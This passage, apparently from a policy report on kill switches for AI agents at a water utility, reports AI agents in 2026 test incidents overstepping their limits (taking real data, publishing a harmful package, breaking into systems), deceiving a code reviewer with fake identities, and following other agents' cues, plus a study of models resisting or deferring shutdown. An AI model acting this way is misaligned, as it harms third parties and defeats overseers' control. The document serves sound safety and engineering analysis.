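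Agents also influenced one another through the message board. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. When another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first took this as authorisation and carried on. Some agents refused to take part, and a few even took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on.

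In the first incident, a fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 took several hundred rows of that company's data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry. The package ran on 15 real systems before the registry's security removed it about an hour later. In the third, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then identified the target as real and stopped. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

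In July, Anthropic called these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. But it later found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had taken harmful risks to complete their task. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly behaved the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This is a good reason not to accept a model's own account of why it did something.

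The same assessment describes a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

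In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's reviewer, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The reviewer refused the code. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task.

AISI's agents also influenced each other without any arrangement between them. One posted public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents reused the accounts it left behind. OpenAI (2026) confirms that GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another company's agent had left exposed.

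These incidents are not fully independent. According to Sibenco, Anthropic's incidents, one at Meta and a second one at OpenAI all arose in the test environment of a single contractor, Irregular. Those incidents are therefore better evidence of how agents respond to one kind of mistake than of how often testers make it. OpenAI's other incident and what happened at AISI involved separate environments with different faults.

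### A gym class in Australia

A much smaller case is in some ways more relevant to utilities because it happened in ordinary use. An Australian man asked his AI assistant, which ran on OpenClaw, to book his morning gym classes. The assistant got around the gym's booking limits and reserved classes months ahead. When he then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list, it removed another customer from the queue, Information Age reports. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) adds that the booking system had no safeguard against one user cancelling another's reservation.

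The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded on 11 August, the day after the news broke. It linked the case to specification gaming and noted that the agent could not reverse what it had done. The agent may also have misread a question about whether something was possible as an instruction to do it. The evidence is thin because it is mainly one user's account to a news organisation. But the agent exploited a weakness in someone else's system during a harmless task, although nobody had asked it to hack anything.

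### What this says about physical plants

No public record so far shows a language-model agent harming a physical infrastructure process without being instructed to. In the known cases of damage or attempted damage, people were in charge.

Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that attackers used commercial AI models against a municipal water utility in Mexico. They got into its office network but failed to compromise its operational technology, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign*. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) reports that hackers altered the water pressure in some towns in August 2026, and officials advised residents to boil their water. Neither attack counts as a control incident. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) shows the difference. Researchers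 found 18,000 posts on a German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, just after human saboteurs had attacked Germany's electricity supply by fairly primitive means.

Laboratory tests show that agents can operate industrial equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports on tests by the consultancy Booz Allen in an isolated industrial lab. The agents achieved every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment within minutes, but they were following instructions. *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (OECD, 2026) reports that researchers in another lab accidentally destroyed an industrial controller while using AI to develop an attack on it, though the work still needed significant human guidance.

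The lack of recorded cases is only mildly reassuring. Few utilities seem to let agents control equipment, so agents have had few opportunities to go wrong. A utility might also mistake an agent's error for an ordinary fault, or decide not to disclose it.

A utility cannot use the test incidents to estimate how likely its own agent is to misbehave, because the testers had asked for hacking and had removed safeguards that customers normally get. The rates also vary widely between tests. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 8% of its runs, while Anthropic's first review found six affected runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. OpenAI reports that the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, but a utility that builds its own agent on the same model would not automatically have that software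 or those instructions.

They do show that agents can find and use access that nobody meant to give them. NIST and its partners now advise organisations to assume, when designing their security, that agents will do this frequently. That advice matters more for an old plant network without authentication than for Hugging Face, which had its own security team.

Utilities can also watch for tasks the agent cannot complete, which are a warning sign. Such tasks contributed to misbehaviour at OpenAI, at AISI and in several of Anthropic's runs, although some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. At the waterworks, a chlorine sensor might stick at a low reading. The agent would raise the target to 2.2, see no change and have no permitted way to meet its goal. A well-behaved agent would report this and wait, but one like those in the tests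 might keep trying other tools. The utility should therefore give the agent an explicit way to report failure, and test the agent with a faulty sensor before relying on it.

### Detection is slower than containment

In most of these incidents, it took far longer to discover the problem than to contain it.

| Incident | Began | Discovered | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents in its own network | 12 May | First signs in late May; full investigation from 19 July | OpenAI stopped the tests |
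| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 9 July | By Hugging Face, within days | Hugging Face cut network access |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April at the earliest | 24 July, in a review of old records | The runs were already over; in one, the model had stopped its attack |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August, in a wider review | The run was already over |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert |

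If the water utility took as long as AISI to notice a problem and respond, 72,000 cubic metres of water would pass the dosing point in the three days before anyone noticed, and another 1,000 in the hour it took to respond. Faster shutdowns would make little difference unless detection also improved. The argument for strict limits on an agent's access is that they work even before anyone notices a problem.

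One objection is that better monitoring could close much of the gap. AISI had no live monitoring of the tests, and its alert came from general network security. OpenAI had software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch such behaviour. But some of its monitors that review records afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the systems as simulated.

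Alerts also help only if people act on them, and OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alert on 27 June. OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The utility's agent could change the dose twice in that time.

A waterworks has one advantage over the laboratories, because it continuously measures what it most needs to protect. A chlorine sensor can detect a large overdose within minutes, even if nobody understands what the agent is doing, but it can't detect that the agent has closed the work order for a failing pump or created a second account for itself. Harm from such actions could go unnoticed for as long as it did at the laboratories, so these are the actions the utility most needs to restrict in advance.

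## What it means to stop an agent

A stop control is any mechanism that lets an authorised person or device halt an agent's actions or remove its ability to act. These mechanisms are popularly called "kill switches", but their effects differ. Suppose the water utility's agent has just sent a harmful chlorine target. If staff shut down the agent's software, the agent sends no more targets, but the controller keeps dosing at the last target it received. If they switch the dosing pump to manual control instead, they can end the overdose, but the agent can still close work orders and send email.

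### Seven kinds of stop

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts kill switches by intervention level, the layer of technology at which the stop takes effect. The levels include the chips and power supply that an AI system needs and the software and communications through which it acts. Each level has at least one intervention owner, who has technical control of the switch and may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI. A stop at any level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network owner might block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre operator might disconnect one chip or the whole building.

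The table applies this approach to the water utility, starting with software and ending with electrical power. The details are illustrative.

| Action | What it halts | What it leaves running | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the task | The agent's next step | Sub-agents, queued jobs, commands already sent; the agent's credentials still work | Shift staff, through the agent's software |
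| End the model process | All further output from that copy of the agent | Sub-agents that run separately, scripts the agent launched, triggers that will start a new copy | IT staff, or the company that hosts the agent |
| Revoke credentials | New logins, and new requests to services that check each time | Access through tokens that have not expired, and through any other account the agent created | Whoever runs the identity system |
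| Block the network path | Every command that has to pass the gateway, including those from sub-agents | The agent's work in the office network; the last target the controller accepted | OT network staff, or shift staff with a button |
| Lock out the actuators and return to manual control | Remote commands to the pump and valves | The agent itself, and its access to every other system | Shift staff at the plant |
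| Roll back changes | Nothing by itself; it restores earlier settings and records | The agent, which may make the same change again; effects in the physical world | Staff with access to backups |
| Cut the power | Everything on that machine or pump | Copies of the agent elsewhere; flows driven by gravity or pressure | Electrical staff, or the data centre's owner |

The utility owns only some of these switches. It can block its own gateway without asking anyone. If it rents its model from an AI company, that company can close the utility's account, but it cannot sensibly shut down a model that thousands of other customers are using. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that whoever orders a stop should first establish the source of the incident, the least disruptive mechanism that would end it, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. A waterworks has to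 answer most of these questions in advance, because chlorine levels could become unsafe before staff find the right person to call.

The table omits messages telling the agent to stop because they work only if the model complies. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the companion report to the Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for AI safety research, define interruptibility more strictly, requiring that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point and that the agent cannot tamper with these controls. They advise developers to build these controls as system privileges outside the agent's reasoning.

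### What a stop leaves behind

Sub-agents are easy to miss. At the utility, an orchestrator might have started a second agent to tidy the sensor history. That agent would have its own credentials and keep running after staff stop the orchestrator. Bengio and colleagues say that retiring an agent safely includes revoking credentials, ending sub-agents and background tasks, releasing cloud and network resources, and preserving audit evidence, but they leave the details to future work. An emergency stop needs much the same steps within minutes, so the utility should keep a current list of everything the agent has started.

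A blocked gateway may queue the agent's commands and release them all when staff reopen it, hours after the conditions that prompted them. The gateway should discard these commands instead. Giving each command an expiry time, after which the supervisory system ignores it, also helps.

Stopping an agent does not undo commands that have already taken effect, so these need a separate remedy. In the Anthropic test where a model published a harmful software package, for example, ending the run would not have removed the package from the registry. Bengio and colleagues hold whoever controls the environment where an agent runs responsible for both halting the agent and reversing its effects. This could be the operator, the platform provider or both.

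Rollback is the usual remedy, and it works well for records. Google Cloud has proposed "agent undo stacks", which, according to Bengio and colleagues, bundle an agent's actions so that staff can reverse them as one unit. If the agent has closed 40 work orders, staff could reopen all 40 together. But rollback cannot undo the delivery of overdosed water. Even restoring a setting requires some judgment, because the earlier chlorine target may be wrong for the river's current condition.

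Rollback also depends on backups that the agent cannot alter. For the draft NIST guide *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack*, Powell, Pease and colleagues (2026) built a small laboratory production line with a conveyor and a robot, and practised responding to three simulated attacks. After the third, which involved an unauthorised command, the recovery procedure restores the controller's program from storage that prevents changes and deletions.

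The order in which responders act also matters, because ending the agent's process may erase whatever it held in working memory, including the plan that led to the harmful command. In one of their scenarios, Powell and colleagues first disconnect a compromised virtual machine from the network so that it can do no more damage, then take a snapshot of it to preserve the evidence. The utility could do the same with the computer that runs its agent, but only after the chlorine is under control.

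### Partial stops

Staff may hesitate to stop an agent if their only option is a complete shutdown. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework instead provides a series of steps called a containment ladder. According to Bengio and colleagues, the response begins by limiting how often the agent may use its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and in critical cases ends with a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover.

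At the utility, the first step might limit the agent to one dosing change every two hours. The second might remove its permission to change the dose but let it keep reading sensors and advising staff. The third would block its access to the plant, and the fourth would shut it down along with its sub-agents. A slightly odd sensor reading would justify the first step, and staff could take that step without much worry about being wrong.

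One weakness of the ladder is that staff may work through it one step at a time while the harm grows. It suits an agent that seems confused better than one that is looking for ways around its limits. If staff refuse an agent and it then tries another route to the same controller, the utility should go straight to blocking its access.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, distinguishes three responses to a failure: stop, escalate to a person, or retry with a revised plan. Retrying is reasonable when a database times out, but it is a poor default after a refusal on safety grounds, because the agents in the 2026 test incidents did much of their damage while retrying.

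### Three ways to stop a machine

Engineers have had to stop dangerous machines for much longer than they have had to stop software agents. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

- **Category 0** removes power from the machine's moving parts immediately. The machine then coasts, drops or brakes mechanically, without any further control.
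- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled halt while the power is still on, and removes the power once it has stopped.
- **Category 2** also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

In a lift, a category 0 stop could leave passengers between floors, while a category 1 stop could first bring the car to a landing. But if the control system is faulty, it may never complete a controlled stop, so cutting the power immediately is safer.

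The categories apply fairly well to AI agents, although the standard does not cover them. Killing an agent's process mid-task resembles category 0. Letting it reach an orderly stopping point and then removing its access resembles category 1, and pausing it with its credentials intact resembles category 2.

Suppose the agent were allowed to switch the plant from one dosing pump to another. It stops the first pump and is about to start the second when staff kill its process, so no chlorine enters the water. A category 1 stop would complete the switch first, but staff should not rely on the agent they are trying to stop to do this. The conventional controller should handle the orderly part of the halt, since it can start the second pump as soon as it detects that neither is running.

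ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires that a single human action trigger the stop, and that the stop be available at all times and override every other function. The stop must be category 0 or 1. It must stay engaged until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must allow a restart without causing one. By analogy, a pause button in the agent's own software is not an emergency stop, because it leaves the agent with its access and may fail when that software fails.

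ISO 13850 also treats the emergency stop as a complement to other safeguards, not a substitute for them, because it depends on a person noticing the danger and reaching the button. In the process industries, IEC 61511 covers safety instrumented systems, which act automatically. Feldgoise and colleagues cite these systems as an established form of kill switch. The utility's second chlorine sensor and relay form a simple safety instrumented system. Engineers assign each safety function a required reliability. At safety integrity level 2, for example, a function must fail less than once per hundred times it is needed, on average.

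IEC 61511 strongly emphasizes keeping such a system separate from the ordinary controls, as the sensor and relay are. Their main advantage is that they need no information about the agent. If the chlorine is too high, the relay cuts power to the pump, whether the cause is an AI agent, an intruder or a broken valve.

Most AI kill switches lack the measurable limit and defined safe state that make a safety system dependable. Engineers can specify a chlorine limit to a tenth of a milligram, but nobody has an equivalent measurement for when an agent is exceeding its authority. Kill switches also often can only turn the agent off, with no safe state defined.

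### Two agents, two safe states

A safe state is a condition of the physical process, so turning the agent off does not necessarily produce one. How far the process is from a safe state when the agent stops depends on what the agent was doing.

An agent that only writes work orders is nearly always safe to switch off in the short run. The pumps run as before, and technicians write their own orders. But the agent may already have closed an order for a failing pump, or a technician may be about to follow its instruction to remove a sensor. Staff therefore have to review its recent orders, but they usually have hours or days to do so.

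Now suppose the utility also had an agent that adjusted the pumps filling the town's storage tank with treated water. The tank holds 900 cubic metres and is two-thirds full. At night the town draws only 400 cubic metres an hour. If staff shut down the agent while the pumps are delivering 1,000 cubic metres an hour, the pumps stay at that setting and the tank overflows in half an hour. If staff instead cut power to the pumps in the morning, when the town draws 1,200 cubic metres an hour, the tank empties in half an hour and the pressure in the pipes falls, which can let dirty water in through leaks.

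A balanced process needs continuous correction, so it is unsafe here to freeze the last setting or switch everything off. Something else has to take over when the agent stops. That could be a conventional controller that starts the pumps when the level is low and stops them when it is high, or an operator at a control panel who still knows how to do the job. The controller is more reliable at night. A utility with neither has no safe way to stop the agent and should not have given it this job.

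Chlorine dosing falls in between. If the agent disappears, the controller can hold a reasonable target for hours, but it will also hold a harmful one. The safety system can cut power to the dosing pump, but undosed water then starts to flow towards the town. To reach a safe state, the plant must also close its outlet or divert the water, and the town must rely on stored water. At an average demand of 1,000 cubic metres an hour, the 600 cubic metres in the tank would last 36 minutes. Staff need to know how long a safe state can last when it has a time limit like this.

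A watchdog timer can handle an agent that stops communicating. The supervisory system gives each of the agent's targets a limited lifetime, such as 20 minutes. If the agent does not renew a target at its next review, the system returns to a default that engineers have approved for current conditions, without anyone having to notice the failure or act. The timer does not stop an agent that keeps renewing a bad target. In that case, a person or another system must revoke the agent's access in time.

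### The timing condition

Process safety time is the time between a dangerous fault and the harm it causes if nothing intervenes. A stop prevents the harm only if

detection + decision + propagation + actuation < process safety time.

Detection is the time until a person or device notices the fault. Decision is the time staff take to choose a response. Propagation is the delay before their order affects the agent's access, and actuation is the time the physical equipment needs to move.

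Suppose the limits on the agent's target have failed and it sets the dose to 10 milligrams per litre instead of 2. The chlorinated water enters a well-mixed tank of 700 cubic metres on its way to the town. Since 1,000 cubic metres pass through every hour, the tank's contents are replaced on average every 42 minutes. Ignoring the chlorine that the water uses up, the concentration after *t* minutes is

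C(t) = 10 − 8e^(−t/42) milligrams per litre.

The concentration starts at 2 milligrams per litre and climbs towards 10. If the utility regards 4 milligrams per litre as harmful, the process safety time is about 12 minutes, which is how long the water takes to reach that level.

A sensor raises the alarm after 90 seconds. Staff take 4 minutes to check that the reading is real and decide to stop the agent. Because this agent keeps resending its own target, a correction typed in by staff holds only after the agent has lost access. The supervisory system then restores the last approved target, and the dosing valve takes 20 seconds to move. Detection, decision and actuation add up to 5 minutes 50 seconds, which leaves 6 minutes 10 seconds for propagation.

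| How staff remove the agent's access | Propagation | Total time | Margin | Chlorine in the tank by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block it at the gateway | 5 s | 5 min 55 s | 6 min 5 s | 3.1 mg per litre |
| Stop renewing credentials that last 5 minutes | Up to 5 min | 10 min 50 s | 1 min 10 s | 3.8 mg per litre |
| Stop renewing credentials that last 15 minutes | Up to 15 min | 20 min 50 s | 8 min 50 s too late | 5.1 mg per litre |

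The two credential figures are worst cases, which assume that the agent obtained a new credential just before staff acted. If staff act at a random moment, the 15-minute credential will expire in time in about four cases out of ten. That is far too unreliable for a safety measure, and a utility that tried the stop once and happened to succeed could easily conclude that it works.

Credential lifetimes matter only where a service accepts a valid token without checking with another system. The per-request checks that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend are therefore much more useful for stopping an agent than short-lived credentials, which are a backup if the gateway fails.

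The 70-second margin is also small enough that one distracted operator would use it up. Many process engineers allow a protective function no more than half the process safety time, or 6 minutes here. The gateway block meets that limit with 5 seconds to spare, but the five-minute credential far exceeds it.

With a gateway block, the decision takes most of the total time, so a faster network would hardly help. If the gateway blocked the agent automatically whenever the tank's concentration rose too quickly, the whole sequence would take 1 minute 55 seconds. This would cause occasional false alarms, but they would do little harm at this plant, because the controller returns to an approved target and the agent loses only a few hours of adjustments. For the agent that balances the flow, an automatic block would be reasonable only if a controller were ready to take over.

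The utility can also lengthen the process safety time. A larger tank would help but is expensive, and a smaller pump may be cheaper. A pump that can deliver only 3 kilograms of chlorine an hour could never raise this tank above 3 milligrams per litre, whatever the agent commanded. The utility would first have to check that it never needs more than that, for example after heavy rain.

Finally, the condition assumes someone detects the fault. If an agent had quietly created a second account, the first term could be a thousand times larger than all the others.

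### What official texts ask for

The six-agency guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners covers many parts of a stop control. The agencies want live monitoring and a way for people to interrupt an agent during a task. When a case is uncertain, the agent should by default stop and refer it to a human reviewer. Its permissions should be restricted automatically if it behaves unexpectedly, and anomalies found in monitoring should trigger alerts or pauses. The agencies also want limits that interrupt long-running tasks and a way to return to an earlier version of the agent that behaved well.

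But the guidance does not mention a dedicated emergency stop or set a response time. An operator could comply with a pause button in the agent's own software that takes effect only when the current step finishes. The default of stopping and escalating also does not help when the agent is confident but wrong, because it applies only when the agent is uncertain. These omissions are understandable in a document about IT environments, where a delay of a few minutes rarely hurts anyone, but they become serious if an operator applies the same advice to a plant.

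The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's standard for agentic AI in government agencies calls for "kill switches, rollback, and secure decommissioning" that rapidly halt an agent, contain the harm and restore the last known safe state. It places these controls under decommissioning, the last stage of a system's life, although an agency might well need a kill switch on the first day. Because the standard was written for government IT, the "last known safe state" is presumably an earlier state of the software. At a waterworks, restoring that state could be dangerous if it brought back a dry day's chlorine target during a flood.

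Bengio and colleagues compare texts from other governments. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" over highly autonomous operations. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, in a case study on the OpenClaw assistant, recommends running kill switches on a control plane separate from the agent, for example in the infrastructure, so that the agent cannot tamper with them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act refers to a "stop" button for high-risk systems, or a similar procedure that lets the system come to a halt in a safe state, which is the closest any of these texts comes to the language of process safety.

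American guidance says more about what should happen before and after an agent is stopped. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) asks organisations to build mechanisms that can rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity. It also asks them to write a control policy that sets a response to each defined scenario, and to build infrastructure that enforces the policy automatically. Johnson reports that the agencies want "shut down policies" to govern when a company should take a model or test offline. The utility's policy might require an immediate block when two sensors read above 2.5 milligrams per litre, which could remove most of the four minutes that staff spent deciding.

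The shift operator at a waterworks should be able to stop an agent alone, and executives should become involved when it is time to decide whether to restart it. According to Johnson, the American agencies want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the relevant risks. This makes sense at an AI company, where a pause costs money and junior staff may be reluctant to order one. After OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert in June, on-call staff let the test continue, and a better-informed executive might have decided otherwise. But it would be dangerous for a utility to copy this advice unchanged, because no executive can be found, briefed and persuaded within four minutes at night.

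### Conditions for restart

Restarting agents too soon can undo a successful stop. After OpenAI rebuilt its overloaded server in July and resumed testing, its agents had a new message board within four days. The rebuild evidently hadn't fixed the weakness that allowed the first one.

Recovery is a separate stage in the practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, and its heading tells organisations to verify and strengthen containment before they resume an agent's activity. The word "strengthen" is important, since merely restoring the old containment would return the agent to an environment it has already escaped. Adapted to the water utility, the conditions could be as follows:

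1. Staff know how the agent caused the harm, or have closed every route by which it could have done so.
2. They have ended its sub-agents, scripts and scheduled triggers, discarded its queued commands and replaced its credentials.
3. They have compared settings, alarm limits and user accounts with a protected copy, and reversed any change they cannot explain.
4. The agent starts with a clean memory. Staff keep a copy of the old one as evidence.
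5. A named manager who did not order the original deployment has approved the restart in writing.
6. The agent returns with fewer permissions than it had before, and earns the rest back.

The fourth condition applies only to AI agents. A conventional controller restarts from its program, but an agent may restart from its notes, which may contain the plan that caused the problem. Bengio and colleagues cite work by the Shanghai AI Lab which found that an agent's memory of specific incidents can make it behave less safely. Some platforms already clear memory by design. Tencent Cloud, for instance, runs each session on its own virtual machine and wipes the memory when the session ends.

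The sixth follows from the advice of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, who recommend that organisations increase an agent's autonomy gradually and reduce it after failures. The utility's agent might only give advice for its first month back, with staff entering every dose change themselves.

The first condition will sometimes be impossible to meet, because a model can respond differently to the same input and the utility may never reproduce the fault. The utility can still restart the agent if the new limits would have prevented the harm regardless of the cause. If it finds neither a cause nor such a limit, it should keep the agent off the plant network.

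### Is the stop control itself a danger?

Security engineers have good reason to worry about adding a stop button that can disable part of a waterworks. An intruder who gains control of it can cause an outage without understanding the plant. An intruder who has already stolen an operator's password might also use the button to force the plant into manual operation. Broader stops are more attractive targets, and Feldgoise and colleagues warn that they cause more collateral disruption even when authorized staff use them.

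A stop button should only block the agent and return the plant to conventional control. It should not be able to select new settings, open valves or switch off the safety system. An attacker who pressed it would then have the same effect as the utility's staff do whenever they service the agent, which is a nuisance in a plant that can run without the agent. A plant that can't run without the agent has a much larger problem, since any crash or network fault would have the same effect as the attack.

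The laboratory system that Powell and colleagues built is a useful model. High-risk alerts appear on a dedicated security panel, where an operator can either acknowledge the alert or press a button to isolate the network. The button makes a security controller send a simple digital signal to a device that acts as a firewall and cuts off external connections. No office computer is involved in this last step, so an intruder would need access to the panel or the security controller to interfere with it. The utility can keep both off the network that the agent uses.

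Automatic stops need more care, because an attacker can trigger them with false sensor readings. Requiring two independent sensors to agree makes this harder, but it also makes the stop slower or less sensitive if one of the sensors fails. The utility therefore has to choose between risking more false stops and risking more late or missed ones. For dosing, it should probably accept more false stops, because each one does little harm.

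It is better to require two people's approval for restarting an agent than for stopping it. Anyone on shift can then stop the agent at once, and no single person or stolen password can restart it. Requiring two approvals for every stop would protect against a malicious insider, but it would lengthen the decision to stop, which is already the slowest step.

### When stopping does more harm than continuing

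The second objection is stronger, and the tank that overflows at night is an example of it. Powell and colleagues similarly warn that intrusion prevention systems, which automatically block suspicious traffic in office networks, are often unsuitable for industrial ones because they may accidentally stop safety control functions. A stop control for AI agents that blocked all traffic through a plant's gateway could do the same if the operators' own commands passed through that gateway.

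A utility can stop an agent in a critical role without losing control of the process if it builds the fallback before deploying the agent and blocks only the agent's identity at the gateway. The conventional controller that takes over may waste some chlorine or electricity, but it is unlikely to poison anyone. Some people think the agent should keep running while staff investigate, which would be sensible if the only alternative were no control at all.

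An immediate block can still come at a bad moment. If the agent is halfway through moving the flow from one tank to another, the block could leave both outlets shut. The utility can reduce this problem by not giving agents such multi-step operations, or by having the conventional controller carry out the whole sequence on a single command. In the second case, the agent decides when to switch tanks, and any block comes either before the switch or after the controller has taken it over.

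The objection is strongest over longer periods. Staff who have not dosed chlorine by hand for two years may do it worse than the agent they have just stopped, and a fallback controller that nobody has adjusted since the agent was installed may no longer suit the plant. Regular drills address both problems, though they make the plant somewhat less efficient on drill days. An operator that considers this loss too great already depends too heavily on the agent.

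### Design requirements

For an agent that can affect a physical process, these arguments lead to a fairly short specification:

- Engineers define the safe state of the process, how long the plant can remain in it, and which device or person takes over when the agent stops.
- At least one stop works outside the agent's software, on equipment the agent cannot reach or reconfigure.
- That stop covers sub-agents, scheduled triggers and queued commands, and leaves operators' own commands and the safety system untouched.
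- In the worst case, detection, decision, propagation and actuation together take no more than half the process safety time. If they take longer, the agent does not control that process.
- One person on shift can trigger the stop without permission, and written thresholds trigger it automatically where a false stop is cheap.
- The stop stays engaged until two authorised people release it, and releasing it does not restart the agent.
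- An independent safety system protects against the worst physical outcomes even if every stop aimed at the agent fails.

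## Whether agents stop when told to

An operator can ask an agent to stop or take away its ability to act, for example by blocking its actions at the gateway. A request works only if the model reads it, ends its work and starts nothing new, whereas a block takes effect whatever the model writes next.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reported experiments from 2025 in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism even when told not to. A reply, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, attributed similar behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro to ambiguous instructions. Most later models stop far more readily, but few stop every time.

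### How a recorded task becomes a test

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measure in detail whether later models stop when told to. They cut off a recording of an agent at work at a random point and insert a message telling the agent to stop. The model under test receives this history and responds as if it had done the work so far. The test software blocks any further commands, so the test measures what the model tries to do, not whether a running program ends.

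The recordings came from three sources, with 50 tasks or sessions from each: SWE-bench Verified (repairing faults in software), Terminal-Bench 2 (jobs at a command line) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with a coding agent). Biyani and colleagues tested seven models at ten points in each recording, with six messages:

- **Direct stop:** a plain request to stop and not continue.
- **Managerial intervention:** a human overseer has requested an emergency halt.
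- **Production incident:** a live system is down and needs the agent's resources.
- **Scheduled shutdown:** an automatic scheduler orders the agent to terminate.
- **Task cancellation:** the team that requested the work has cancelled it.
- **Token-budget warning:** the agent has used 95% of its allowance of tokens, the units of text that models process, and must stop now.

In each of the 63,000 planned tests, the agent could verify that the message came from its operator. The test software signed the message, together with the task's identifier and the time, using a fresh private key. The agent's instructions already contained a short code derived from the matching public key, called its fingerprint. The agent could terminate, defer, reject or ask for a signature check. If it asked, the software checked the signature outside the agent's workspace and returned the result, and the agent then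 had to decide. An agent that stopped without asking for a check still counted as compliant.

### How often the agents stopped

The table shows how often each model deferred or rejected the stop, or tried to keep working. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The last column gives the share of tests in which the model actually stopped, in the setting where it did worst.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat | Lowest share that stopped |
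|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% (0.6–1.2) | 11.7% (9.5–13.9) | 6.1% (5.0–7.2) | 73.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% (1.5–6.2) | 8.5% (6.3–10.9) | 1.7% (1.1–2.4) | 71.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% (0.2–0.5) | 3.9% (3.2–4.8) | 1.8% (1.2–2.4) | 93.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% (0.3–1.0) | 1.1% (0.6–1.7) | 0% | 98.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% (0.2–0.8) | 0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | under 0.1% | 0.3% (0.0–0.8) | 0% | 98.0% |
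| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) | 0% | 0% | 93.9% |

The last column looks worse because Biyani and colleagues counted some replies, such as empty or malformed ones, as neither stopping nor carrying on. DeepSeek gave such a reply in 20% of the Terminal-Bench tests. Many of these replies may be harmless, but they would not confirm to staff that the agent had stopped. On this stricter count, no model reached a 99% stop rate in all three settings.

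The wording of the message mattered a lot for some models. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply with 27.5% of production-incident messages but only 2.3% of task cancellations. Across all models on that benchmark, 71% of the non-compliant replies to incident messages described the message as suspicious. This is a problem for utilities because real emergency messages, like fraudulent ones, are urgent, unexpected and short on explanation.

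The timing of the stop message also mattered, but its effect varied. Qwen's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% near the start of a recording to 2.9% near the end, as it questioned fewer of the messages. DeepSeek's non-compliance on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. A utility that tested one stop message at one moment would learn little about how an agent responds to other messages or at other moments.

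### The reasons they gave

Biyani and colleagues used a separate model to label the reason in each non-compliant reply. These labels describe what the agents wrote, which may not be what caused their behaviour. On SWE-bench, 52% of the replies gave no reason. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was suspicion, at 39%. Most of those suspicious replies came from Qwen, and few came after the agent had run the signature check that could have resolved its suspicion.

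Agents also prioritized the task in 12% of non-compliant replies on SWE-bench, 22% on Terminal-Bench and 26% on SWE-chat. Others wrote that they had nearly finished. A few treated the token-budget warning as a deadline. Kimi, for example, wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

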